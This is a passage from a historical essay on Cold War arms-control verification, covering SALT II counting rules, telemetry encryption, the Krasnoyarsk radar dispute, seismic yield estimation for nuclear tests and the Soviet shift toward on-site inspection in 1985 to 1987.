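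But the American proposal covered testing, and the same talking points describe testing and deployment as the most verifiable activities. Other states can observe a flight test by radar, and a state that has never tested a MIRV is unlikely to stake its security on one. After the Soviet delegation renewed its offer in November 1970, a government advisory committee recommended adding a flight-test ban to the Soviet terms. Its memorandum, held by the National Security Archive, says the committee's studies suggested that the United States could monitor such a ban adequately. It also points out that Washington had never proposed a flight-test ban without on-site inspection.

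American officials therefore demanded inspectors for a ban where they were least needed to check Soviet missiles. Only the Soviet Union had a technical reason to insist on inspection, because the United States had already done enough testing to deploy, but the Soviets still refused it.

It is harder to establish whether the White House attached the condition in order to kill the ban. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* reports that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had rejected a complete ban on MIRV testing and deployment. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, places the opponents of a ban in the White House and the Pentagon. In the 1969 minutes, however, Nixon gives a different reason for bringing up inspection, "if you give it away get something for it", which suggests that he wanted a bargaining chip. The two motives would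 have looked the same in the negotiations until one side offered a trade, and the Americans never offered to drop inspection in return for a Soviet test ban.

The evidence does not show that the demand for inspection sabotaged a test ban. A ban did not technically require inspection, and the demand gave opponents in Washington a respectable reason to make an offer they expected Moscow to refuse. But no one offered a ban without inspection, so it is unknown whether dropping the demand would have produced a treaty. It might not have, because the Soviet proposal left testing unrestricted and a ban would have kept the Soviet Union behind the United States.

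Both sides then built MIRVs. *Diverting the Arms Race* argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviet programme would advance. It also follows Kissinger's attempts in 1973 and 1974 to regain through SALT II what he had passed up. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that the growth in Soviet warheads, which SALT had not constrained, was central to the American fears of vulnerability that fed the military build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

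### SALT II: if one missile has been tested, they all count

By the mid-1970s, negotiators had to limit a weapon that satellites could not detect. They used counting rules, which assign an agreed number of weapons to something observable, such as a silo or a missile type. They did not try to determine what each missile actually carried.

The SALT II treaty of June 1979 (Federation of American Scientists' text) set nested limits. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Up to 1,320 of these could be launchers for MIRV missiles or bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Within that number, up to 1,200 could be MIRV missile launchers, and up to 820 of those launchers could be on land.

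The treaty used flight tests to decide which launchers fell under the MIRV ceilings. If a state had ever tested a missile type with two or more separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a MIRV missile, even if some carried only one warhead. If the state had used a type of silo to test or launch such a missile, every silo of that type counted too, apart from test and training silos. The treaty also counted every launcher at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Ukraine where silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for MIRV missiles.

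The rule deliberately overcounts MIRVed missiles. If a state puts single warheads on some of its MIRV missiles, they still count as MIRVed, so the other side never has to look under a nose cone.

Another clause capped the warheads on each existing type of land-based missile at the most that the type had carried in a test before 1 May 1979. The two governments wrote down the numbers:

| Missile type | American name, if different | Most warheads tested |
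|---|---|---|
| RS-16 (Soviet, land) | SS-17 | 4 |
| RS-18 (Soviet, land) | SS-19 | 6 |
| RS-20 (Soviet, land) | SS-18 | 10 |
| RSM-50 (Soviet, submarine) | SS-N-18 | 7 |
| Minuteman III (American, land) | | 7 |
| Poseidon C-3 (American, submarine) | | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (American, submarine) | | 7 |

With these figures anyone could work out how many warheads the treaty allowed, although it set no overall warhead limit. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for the SS-18, its heaviest missile. The treaty banned new fixed silos and banned converting silos for lighter missiles into silos for heavy ones, so the number could not rise. At ten warheads each, the ceiling was

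308 × 10 = 3,080 warheads.

That left 820 − 308 = 512 launchers for other land-based MIRV missiles. If all of them held SS-19s with six warheads each, they would add 3,072 warheads, for a total of 6,152. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly used this arithmetic against the treaty in *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*. Her multiplication is correct, but the total is the most the treaty would have permitted, not the number of warheads the Soviet Union had. Without the treaty, neither the number of launchers nor the number of warheads per missile would have been capped.

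General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks, also opposed the treaty because of these numbers. He recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that American officials at first worried little about Soviet warhead totals, because American missiles were more accurate. Once Soviet accuracy caught up, the totals mattered a great deal. The 1972 limit had been designed around what sensors could count, and by 1979 it allowed what American planners feared most, a large number of accurate Soviet warheads.

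Another weakness was that the Soviet Union could not verify how many warheads each deployed Minuteman III carried. The United States had tested the missile with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three. Judging by the tests, 100 silos could hold 700 warheads, rather than the 300 the United States claimed. In the treaty, the United States promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three. The Soviet Union could check the tests by radar, but the two sides did not let inspectors count the warheads on selected deployed missiles until START I.

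Negotiators also had to stop states from disguising tests of larger loads. A bus could perform the manoeuvres for releasing 12 warheads but release only ten, and its designers would still learn most of what they needed. The treaty therefore counted each release manoeuvre as a warhead, even if nothing was released. It also banned fitting existing missiles with warheads lighter than those already tested, since lighter warheads would leave room for more.

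The treaty relied on visible features that affect what a plane can do, which it called functionally related observable differences, to distinguish heavy bombers from similar aircraft. Removing the bomb bay would count as such a difference, but painting a stripe would not. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 tankers, built on the same design as one of its heavy bombers, so that American satellites could see they were unable to carry out a bomber's mission.

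SALT II also required each side to keep an agreed set of figures for its own forces, in ten categories, and to update them at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission. This fell far short of inspection, but the Soviet government was now supplying numbers it had previously left the Americans to estimate, and inspectors under later treaties began by checking such lists.

### Telemetry and the listening posts in Iran

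Most of the limits on missile types depended on flight tests. Telemetry was the best evidence of what happened in a test, because it gave readings of acceleration, fuel flow and engine pressure.

By Newton's second law, mass equals force divided by acceleration. Suppose engine readings show that a bus is producing 10,000 newtons of thrust while accelerating at 2.00 metres per second squared. Its mass is then 5,000 kilograms. If the acceleration jumps to 2.13 after a release and the thrust has not changed, the mass has fallen to about 4,700 kilograms, so the released object weighed roughly 300 kilograms. Repeating this calculation through the flight gives the number of objects released and the weight of each.

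Verifying SALT II required that kind of precision. Each side could introduce only one new type of land-based missile, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from those of an existing type. For a missile that could lift 4,000 kilograms, analysts had to detect a change of 200 kilograms, and photographs were little help with that.

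In early 1979, a few months before the treaty's signing, the United States lost two listening posts in northern Iran when the revolution overthrew the Shah. They had faced the Soviet test range at Tyura-Tam in Kazakhstan, about 1,000 kilometres away. Distance mattered because the signals travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them. At a distance *d*, the curve hides everything below a height of about

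*h* = *d*² / 2*R*

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,370 kilometres. From 1,000 kilometres away, a receiver at ground level picks up a missile once it climbs above about 80 kilometres, and a receiver on a mountain picks it up sooner. From eastern Turkey, about twice as far away, the missile must climb above 300 kilometres. By then the first stage has long since burned out, and the readings from it are gone.

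The loss damaged the treaty's chances in the Senate. Senator John Glenn, who supported arms control in general, said the United States could not verify SALT II adequately until it had replaced the posts. The Carter administration replied that ships, aircraft, satellites and other ground stations could fill much of the gap. Both could be right, because the remaining sensors still detected every launch and the dispute was over how precisely they could measure the missile. The episode also exposed a weakness in relying on national technical means. The treaty barred the Soviet Union from interfering with American sensors, but it did not bind the third country where some of the best ones stood.

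### The dispute over encryption

Soviet engineers had meanwhile begun to encrypt some of their telemetry. Radar could still track the missiles, but American analysts could no longer read the encrypted data. A total ban on encryption would have been easy to check, but Moscow would not accept one. Telemetry carries far more information than is needed to verify a treaty, including details of guidance and reliability that would help an enemy judge how well a missile works.

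The negotiators compromised in an understanding attached to Article XV. Each side was free to encrypt, except that it could not deliberately deny telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Each state therefore had to separate the readings its rival needed for verification from others its rival wanted. This is the same problem of collateral information that arises on military bases.

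The clause did not say which readings were needed for verification or who would decide. To prove that a particular encrypted channel impeded verification, American officials would have had to explain what they could no longer measure, which would have revealed what American receivers had been able to pick up and decode. In the 1980s Soviet representatives in the Commission asked Washington to specify the data it was missing, and Washington declined.

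The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to set the treaty aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the two governments then observed the main limits informally. When Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986, he listed encrypted telemetry among the Soviet violations, along with a second new type of land-based missile and more launchers and bombers than the treaty allowed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

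His charge about encryption is difficult to judge from outside. Encrypting a test's telemetry did not in itself break the rule, and the evidence that would show whether the encryption hid something relevant was secret on both sides. The drafters had agreed on a sentence that each government could interpret in its own favour. START I later replaced that sentence with a duty to hand over telemetry from nearly all test flights.

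### Why Smith preferred satellites to inspectors

Halsted recalls that Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 agreements, once testified that he would rather monitor the ABM Treaty by national technical means (remote sensors) than by on-site inspection, because inspection could raise ambiguities. The evidence is a single sentence written years later by someone arguing against reliance on inspectors, and Smith had a natural interest in defending a treaty that had none. But his reason is serious, and Halsted's own argument helps explain it.

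Halsted imagines a case in which a satellite detects something suspicious, US officials demand a visit, and the inspectors find nothing. The officials might feel reassured, or they might decide that the Soviets had moved the evidence before the inspectors arrived. He thinks people would trust a clean report mainly when they already believed the other side was complying, so inspections could leave them less confident than before.

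An inspection that finds nothing can't rationally increase suspicion by itself, though it is weak evidence of compliance when inspectors are easy to fool. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a site is hiding a violation and that inspectors would find it 40% of the time. If they find nothing, the official's estimate should fall to about 20%. Incidents during the visit can increase suspicion, such as a locked door, a two-hour delay at the gate, or a guard who won't allow a photograph. The host may have an innocent reason for each of these, such as protecting a secret unrelated to the treaty. Satellite photography avoids such incidents because it doesn't require anyone's cooperation at the time.

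Smith's preference suited the ABM Treaty, which dealt with large radars and launchers that took years to build. Even for these, remote sensors were better at showing that a structure existed than at proving what it was for. His reasoning was weaker for MIRVs, because satellites avoided awkward incidents at the silo but could not see the warheads.

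## Two disputes that remote sensors could not settle: the Krasnoyarsk radar and the size of Soviet nuclear tests

In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking two agreements that American officials could check only from outside the country. American satellites had photographed a large radar in Siberia, and distant seismometers had recorded Soviet nuclear tests that seemed more powerful than allowed. The sensors had worked, but the two governments disagreed about the radar's purpose and the size of the explosions. Later visits to Soviet territory did much more to settle the dispute about the tests than the one about the radar.

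### A radar 760 kilometres from the border

Missile defence needs large radars to find incoming warheads and direct interceptors at them. These radars take years to build, so a country that began building them inland would reveal early that it might be planning to defend its whole territory. But both superpowers also wanted large radars just to warn of an attack, and the two kinds can look alike from above, so Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar in that position can detect approaching warheads but can't track them across the interior.

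American analysts identified the Siberian radar in July 1983 near Abalakovo, in the Krasnoyarsk region, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report that is now public. The radar stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia, so it broke both parts of the rule. Its receiving antenna was 95 metres long and would probably rise to 86 metres.

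Despite its size, the radar had gone unnoticed for some time. The analysts compared it with photographs of a similar radar at Pechora, whose construction history they knew, and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, puts the delay at about 18 months and says American intelligence had not known to look there. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the delay to cloud and the long northern nights. The radar was still only about half built when the analysts found it, and they thought its exterior could be complete by 1986, so Washington knew about it before it could operate.

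### Early warning, missile defence or tracking satellites

Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed a large radar to do anywhere in the country. But according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), the radar was part of a plan for new early-warning radars that the Soviet government approved in September 1979. Officials hoped that calling it a space-tracking radar would avoid trouble with the treaty. It would have tracked some objects in space, but it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and at Gabala in Azerbaijan.

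The satellite photographs already gave good reasons to doubt the Soviet explanation. Interpreters found that the antennas leaned back 20 degrees from the vertical, the same angle as on known Soviet early-warning radars. A Soviet radar built mainly to track satellites used several antennas, at angles from 20 to 80 degrees, to cover the whole sky. The direction the radar faced also suited early warning, because it would close a gap in Soviet coverage to the north-east.

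Some American officials feared that the radar might serve a more dangerous purpose, battle management, which meant tracking incoming warheads and assigning interceptors to destroy them. The angle of the antennas was weaker evidence against this, since the battle-management radars near Moscow leaned back 25 degrees, only five degrees more than the Krasnoyarsk radar. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) describes a split in Washington. The Pentagon stressed that the radar could become part of a nationwide defence, while CIA officials said it could give early warning.

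This disagreement affected how dangerous the radar seemed but hardly affected whether it broke the treaty. The treaty banned both early-warning and battle-management radars at that site, so only the space-tracking explanation could have excused the radar. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, was among several prominent Americans who publicly criticised the Soviets over it, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019).

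Some Soviet officials privately agreed. Katayev (1986), a memo by an official in the Communist Party's defence department, says the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward. It also records that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for monitoring space. So by the end of 1986, at least part of the Soviet government knew that its public explanation was false.

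### Four hours inside the radar

In early September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group of Americans into the site. Three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, went with four congressional staff members and two scientists. The trip grew out of contacts between Soviet scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that also worked on arms control.

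The visitors spent about four hours there and saw several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter building. They took around a thousand photographs and brought home concrete samples. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that the visitors found cheap construction, at least two years of work still to do and no reinforcement against a nuclear blast. They concluded that the radar was unlikely ever to be useful for missile defence and did not violate the treaty "at this time".

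Their evidence supported the first conclusion better than the second. A radar meant to direct a nuclear battle ought to survive nearby explosions, and this one probably would not have. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* notes that some visitors made too much of finding the radar above ground, because radars don't work well underground. It also reports that Anthony Battista, the group's electronics expert, thought the radar was most likely meant for early warning, which it would have done with marginal efficiency. If Battista was right, the radar's location violated the ABM Treaty, however badly the Soviets had built it.

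The State Department replied that nothing in the visitors' findings changed its view and that the Soviet Union had to dismantle the radar. It also warned that Moscow wanted publicity before a meeting of foreign ministers. The visit was a guided tour by invitation, and the visitors had no treaty right to choose the time, go everywhere or come back. They could see how the Soviets had built the radar, but not how its operators would use it once it was finished.

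The tour revealed things that had little to do with the treaty, especially the poor quality of Soviet construction. Fear of similar embarrassment had kept another site closed earlier that year. In February the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to the laser test range at Sary Shagan, which the Pentagon had described as a threat to satellites. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reproduces the response in which party staff warned that visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was. The leadership refused the proposal. The refusal fits Khrushchev's earlier explanation that inspectors would have discovered Soviet weakness, though old lasers were less sensitive than a shortage of missiles.

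### From detection to demolition

On 23 October 1987 Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction of the radar would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantlement. A month later six senior Soviet officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, signed *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (1987), a paper on how to get something in return.

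The paper suggested linking the halt at Krasnoyarsk to American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. Moscow argued that these also broke the ABM Treaty because they stood outside American territory, while Washington said it was modernising existing radars. As a last resort, the officials would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. The paper calls "all other" American accusations untrue, which comes close to admitting that the accusation about Krasnoyarsk was true.

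Moscow next tried to keep the building by turning it over to Soviet scientists. American officials considered this insufficient, according to an editorial note from the Office of the Historian. A State Department memo helps explain why. Dismantlement was meant both to remove the early-warning capability and to restore the lead time for building such a radar. If the huge structure remained standing, the Soviet Union could have re-equipped it much faster than it could build a new one.

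In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar unconditionally. Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. A CIA report had given much the same explanation in June 1986. On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, was "an open violation" of the treaty, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

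Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, since Shevardnadze had signed the bargaining paper almost two years earlier. The public admission came six years and three months after American analysts found the radar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), there was no evidence until May 1990 that dismantling had begun.

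The long delay came more from politics than from missing evidence. Satellites had established the radar's location and direction in 1983, and the violation rested on those facts. Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce long-range weapons, and Washington would not let the matter drop. The visit may have helped by making it normal to discuss the site openly, but no document shows that it produced the admission.

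### How large was the explosion?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Because weapon designers can't predict a bomb's power exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The treaty also provided for an exchange of data on geology and past tests, but did not enter into force until 1990. Until then, each government had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves.

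Seismologists used a formula of this kind:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *Y* is the explosion's yield, or energy, in kilotons, and *m* is the magnitude that distant stations calculate from the first waves to arrive. These are compression waves, or P-waves, which travel down through the Earth and come up near the station. Seismologists estimate the constants *a* and *b* from explosions of known yield, and the values differ from place to place.

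Most American data came from the Nevada Test Site, where hot rock in the upper mantle absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older, cooler and more rigid, and absorbs less. Distant stations therefore record a stronger signal from an explosion there than from an equal one in Nevada.

Reasonable constants are *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for the Soviet site, and 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada. A Soviet test exactly at the limit would then produce a magnitude of

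*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ 150 ≈ 6.08.

An analyst who used the Nevada constants would calculate

log₁₀ *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.67, so *Y* ≈ 470 kilotons.

Without a correction, a lawful test would appear to be three times the limit. The same explosion in Nevada would have measured about 5.68, so the difference in geology adds 0.4 to the magnitude. American analysts corrected for this difference, but a partial correction still leaves a large error. If they subtracted only 0.2, the test would appear to be about 265 kilotons.

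Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who helped arrange the joint seismic work with the Soviets, argued that this had caused the American accusations. He told American physicists in a talk, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1987), that Washington had corrected too little and that better analysis had removed the evidence of Soviet violations. Cochran was campaigning for a complete test ban, so he had reason to favour this reading. But the geology supported him, and measurements in Kazakhstan could check it.

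### Three seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. Reagan refused, citing doubts about verification. In May 1986 the NRDC proposed that American and Soviet scientists run seismic stations together near both countries' test sites. Velikhov got Soviet approval within a week, over strong objections from the military. The NRDC raised about a million dollars in three weeks, and its team set up the first station at Karkaralinsk on 9 July. By the end of August there were two more, at Bayanaul and Karasu. All three were about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

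The scientists began with portable recorders and seismometers on the surface, then installed instruments in granite boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where wind and other surface disturbances caused less noise. The borehole instruments could pick up high-frequency waves that fade before they reach stations abroad. One group of American seismologists had argued that 40 such stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton even if the Soviets muffled explosions in large cavities. Cochran reported that the first data from Kazakhstan were consistent with the assumptions behind this claim. This was encouraging, but far from a trial of the whole network.

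The stations could also help correct the magnitude error without recording any Soviet tests. When the United States exploded a bomb in Nevada, both the Kazakh stations and well-studied stations elsewhere recorded it. If the signal in Kazakhstan was unusually strong after scientists allowed for distance, the rock there was absorbing little of it. Since a seismic wave loses the same amount of energy in either direction along a path, scientists could apply this result to Soviet explosions recorded abroad.

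The Soviet military had accepted the project on condition that the instruments be off during Soviet tests. After testing resumed on 26 February 1987, an officer flew to each station a few days before every explosion to seal the equipment, and someone had to return afterwards to restart it. The stations were out of action about half the time. Cochran said they still served their main purpose, which was to show that scientists could detect secret tests. The instruments would have been running during any test that Moscow had not announced, and the Americans could tell from each order to switch them off that a test was coming.

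The Reagan administration also obstructed the project. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations in Nevada only if they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. Moscow refused, so the seismologists had seven days in the country and chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples in California.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

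In the American method, called CORRTEX, technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable from the bottom up. Electronic pulses sent down the cable measured its remaining length from moment to moment, which gave the speed of the shock wave. Lamb, a physicist who studied the method, explains that the initial speed increases with the yield.

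The measurement depends heavily on knowing the distance from the bomb to the cable. In the ideal case of a very strong shock in uniform material, the radius *R* at a time *t* after the explosion follows

*R* ∝ (*Yt*² / *ρ*)^(1/5)

where *ρ* is the density. The calculated yield therefore varies with the fifth power of the radius, and a 5% error in distance would change it by about 28%. Real rock behaves less simply, but the difficulty was one of the main Soviet objections. Soviet experts said that uncertainty about the rock and the position of the cable could put the result out by a factor of two or more, and that a host who wanted to cheat could supply false information about both. CORRTEX was also more intrusive than seismology because it brought foreign technicians, and a cable that might pick up electrical signals from the bomb, very close to a nuclear device.

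The two governments agreed to try it on two explosions, an American one in Nevada in August 1988 and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each was to be between 100 and 150 kilotons, large enough for CORRTEX to work well. Scientists from both countries measured the shock wave at each site, while seismic stations elsewhere recorded the explosions, so that they could compare the two methods.

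For the Soviet test, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined P-waves with surface waves and estimated 113 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated 118 kilotons from waves that travel mainly through the Earth's crust, recorded at four stations within 750 kilometres. They used a formula from Nevada, which worked reasonably well because crustal waves largely avoid the deeper rock that distorts the P-wave comparison.

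On the day of the Soviet test Reagan claimed that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive, in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). But the close seismic estimates also supported the Soviet view that routine measurements beside the bomb were unnecessary. Once scientists know the yield of one explosion, they can put it into the formula with its magnitude and solve for *a*, if *b* is already known:

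*a* = *m* − *b* log₁₀ *Y*

They can then use the corrected formula on every test recorded at the same place, including tests from years earlier. A few days on the site could therefore permanently improve the readings from distant stations. No measurement from the radar visit could be reused elsewhere in this way.

The correction had limits. Geology varies even within a test site, so a value of *a* from one part may be slightly wrong for another. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of some past tests, which gave outsiders another check. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* found that including them barely changed its formula, with *a* = 4.48 and *b* = 0.79. With those constants, a magnitude of 6.08 means about 107 kilotons rather than 150, though part of the gap may come from differences in how magnitude was calculated. Analysts could now rule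 out a 470-kiloton test, but they still could not reliably distinguish 140 kilotons from 160. An announced explosion at a known site also could not show whether a country was testing secretly elsewhere.

A new protocol to the treaty, signed in June 1990, adopted both methods. For any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, the other country could measure the shock wave beside the explosion and record it at three seismic stations on the host's territory. For any test planned to exceed 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the site and take rock samples. The protocol took effect with the treaty on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so American teams never used these rights at a Soviet explosion.

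## Why Soviet policy changed, 1985 to 1987

The American seismologists in Kazakhstan and the congressmen at Krasnoyarsk were guests whom the Soviet government could have sent home at any time. In the same years, it also began to accept inspections it had no right to refuse. When talks on military exercises in Europe opened in Stockholm in January 1984, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called on-site inspection "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*). By the spring of 1987, his successors were offering the United States more inspection than it wanted.

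The policy Gromyko stated was long-standing, but not as old as the Soviet state. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), written by two members of the Soviet Foreign Ministry, traces its history. In March 1928 Moscow proposed a disarmament treaty with on-site inspection wherever there was good reason to suspect cheating. The United States strongly opposed such checks and had told its negotiators that it would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies. By the late 1940s the two countries had switched positions. According to *Verification*, Western insistence on inspectors then created distrust that became "a stable bias against on-site inspection", and Moscow would consider inspectors only as part of general and complete disarmament.

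### Offers of inspection in early 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 14 January 1986 he wrote to Reagan proposing that all states abolish their nuclear weapons by the end of 1999, and he published the plan the next day. In the first of three stages, the superpowers would halve the nuclear weapons that could reach each other's territory and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. According to an editorial note from the Office of the Historian, the letter provided for verification by national technical means and on-site inspection.

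The offer extended an existing Soviet position. Moscow had always said it would admit inspectors once real disarmament began, and it now offered to admit them for partial steps as well. In February General Nikolai Chervov, who ran the General Staff's treaty department, told a West Berlin broadcaster that Moscow would destroy its SS-20 medium-range missiles in Europe in front of international inspectors if NATO did the same. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reports that West German experts considered this the first detailed explanation of Gorbachev's proposal by someone close to him. On 4 April Gorbachev told visiting American congressmen that he would "accept any forms of oversight", according to the National Security Archive.

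Three weeks later, on 26 April, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine. The government told the public nothing for two days, and by then Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Gorbachev had already offered inspection in January and again in April, so the accident can't explain why he first did so. It is a popular explanation for the new openness because it showed Soviet leaders that secrecy could fail and still harm them.

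The Chernobyl accident may have made it easier to turn Soviet offers of inspection into obligations. In the last week of August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unexpectedly frank account of the accident, and in the same month Soviet delegates in Stockholm accepted compulsory inspection. The timing is only circumstantial evidence of a link. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, is the most detailed account of Moscow's decisions on nuclear weapons in these years, and it does not mention Chernobyl.

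### The Stockholm Document

The Stockholm conference brought together 35 states, including nearly all of Europe, the United States and Canada, to make a surprise attack harder. An army preparing to invade can pretend to be on exercise, so the NATO countries wanted advance notice of large exercises and a right to check them. For the first year and a half, the Soviet bloc preferred general declarations against the use of force.

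In August 1986 the chief Soviet delegate, Oleg Grinevsky, told reporters that Moscow would accept inspections up to a yearly quota, and he had one or two in mind. "Until the quota has been used up, we would have to accept them," he said. At the end of the month Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, came to Stockholm and told the conference that the Soviet Union would allow inspection.

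Soviet military chiefs did not usually address diplomatic meetings. By doing so, Akhromeyev signalled to Western governments that the army would honour the promise, and he made it harder for his officers to resist letting the inspectors in. We can't tell from the speech whether he had argued for inspection in Moscow or was carrying out an order.

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) required 42 days' written notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. At 17,000 troops the host also had to invite observers from all the other states. A state that doubted whether another was following these rules could demand an inspection, on these terms:

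- It had to give its reasons, but the host could not delay the visit by disputing them.
- The host had to reply within 24 hours and let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request.
- Up to four inspectors could spend 48 hours in the area, on the ground, in the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars.
- No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state.

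Khrushchev had also offered three inspections a year to check for nuclear tests in 1963, when Kennedy wanted seven. Three were enough at Stockholm because the inspectors had less to find. Seismometer readings left dozens of tremors a year unexplained, while an army of 13,000 in the field is hard to hide from satellites, so inspectors were needed only when a government was unsure what the troops were doing. Moscow had also dropped the idea of "invitational" inspections that had troubled American negotiators in 1963, so the host had to accept any inspection within the quota.

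The agreement exposed few secrets. At most, twelve foreign inspectors could spend a total of six days a year in the European part of the Soviet Union. The host could keep them out of military installations, ships, aircraft and vehicles, so an inspector could count the tanks in a field but had no right to look inside one. The host could also declare small areas off limits, as long as it didn't use them to hide an exercise.

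The rules took effect on 1 January 1987. States carried out five inspections that year, one of them by the United States, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency. Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, later looked at the first 18 inspections. The reports suggested that governments had meant to follow the rules every time, though he had heard rumours that some visits fell short of the spirit of the agreement.

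This was a useful first test of whether Moscow would let inspectors in when it had no right to refuse, but a poor test of whether it would open a place it considered secret. Still, Stockholm broke with the old policy in a way the January plan had not. Soviet diplomats had said for forty years that inspection without disarmament was spying, and they had now agreed to inspection under a document that removed no weapons.

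### Separating the missiles in Europe from the rest

In October 1986 Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik, Iceland, and came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons. The Soviet side had insisted on a single deal covering medium-range missiles, long-range weapons, and limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence research programme. Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory, so the whole deal failed. The 1987 missile treaty and its inspections depended on a later decision to separate the three subjects.

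In early February 1987, American visitors from the Council on Foreign Relations, a private foreign policy institute, urged this separation. The group included Henry Kissinger. Akhromeyev told them that Moscow was ready to move ahead, but only on the whole package. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent Gorbachev a long memorandum in favour of splitting up the package.

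The National Security Archive (2019) finds it surprising that Yakovlev based his argument mainly on American politics rather than Soviet security. The scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, whose term would end in January 1989. Yakovlev thought that only a bold Soviet move could produce a treaty in the time left. Announcing the move would also distract Europeans from the resumption of Soviet nuclear tests.

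The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, agreed the next day. Gromyko made the formal proposal, though the Archive thinks the leaders had probably settled the matter beforehand. Every member present spoke in favour, including Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov. Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February.

More generous offers on inspection followed within weeks. Savranskaya and Blanton write that in late March the Soviets proposed inspection "anytime anywhere", though elsewhere in the chapter they say Moscow accepted such a proposal. On 14 April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State Shultz a more thorough system than the United States was prepared to accept.

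### Testing the explanations against the dates

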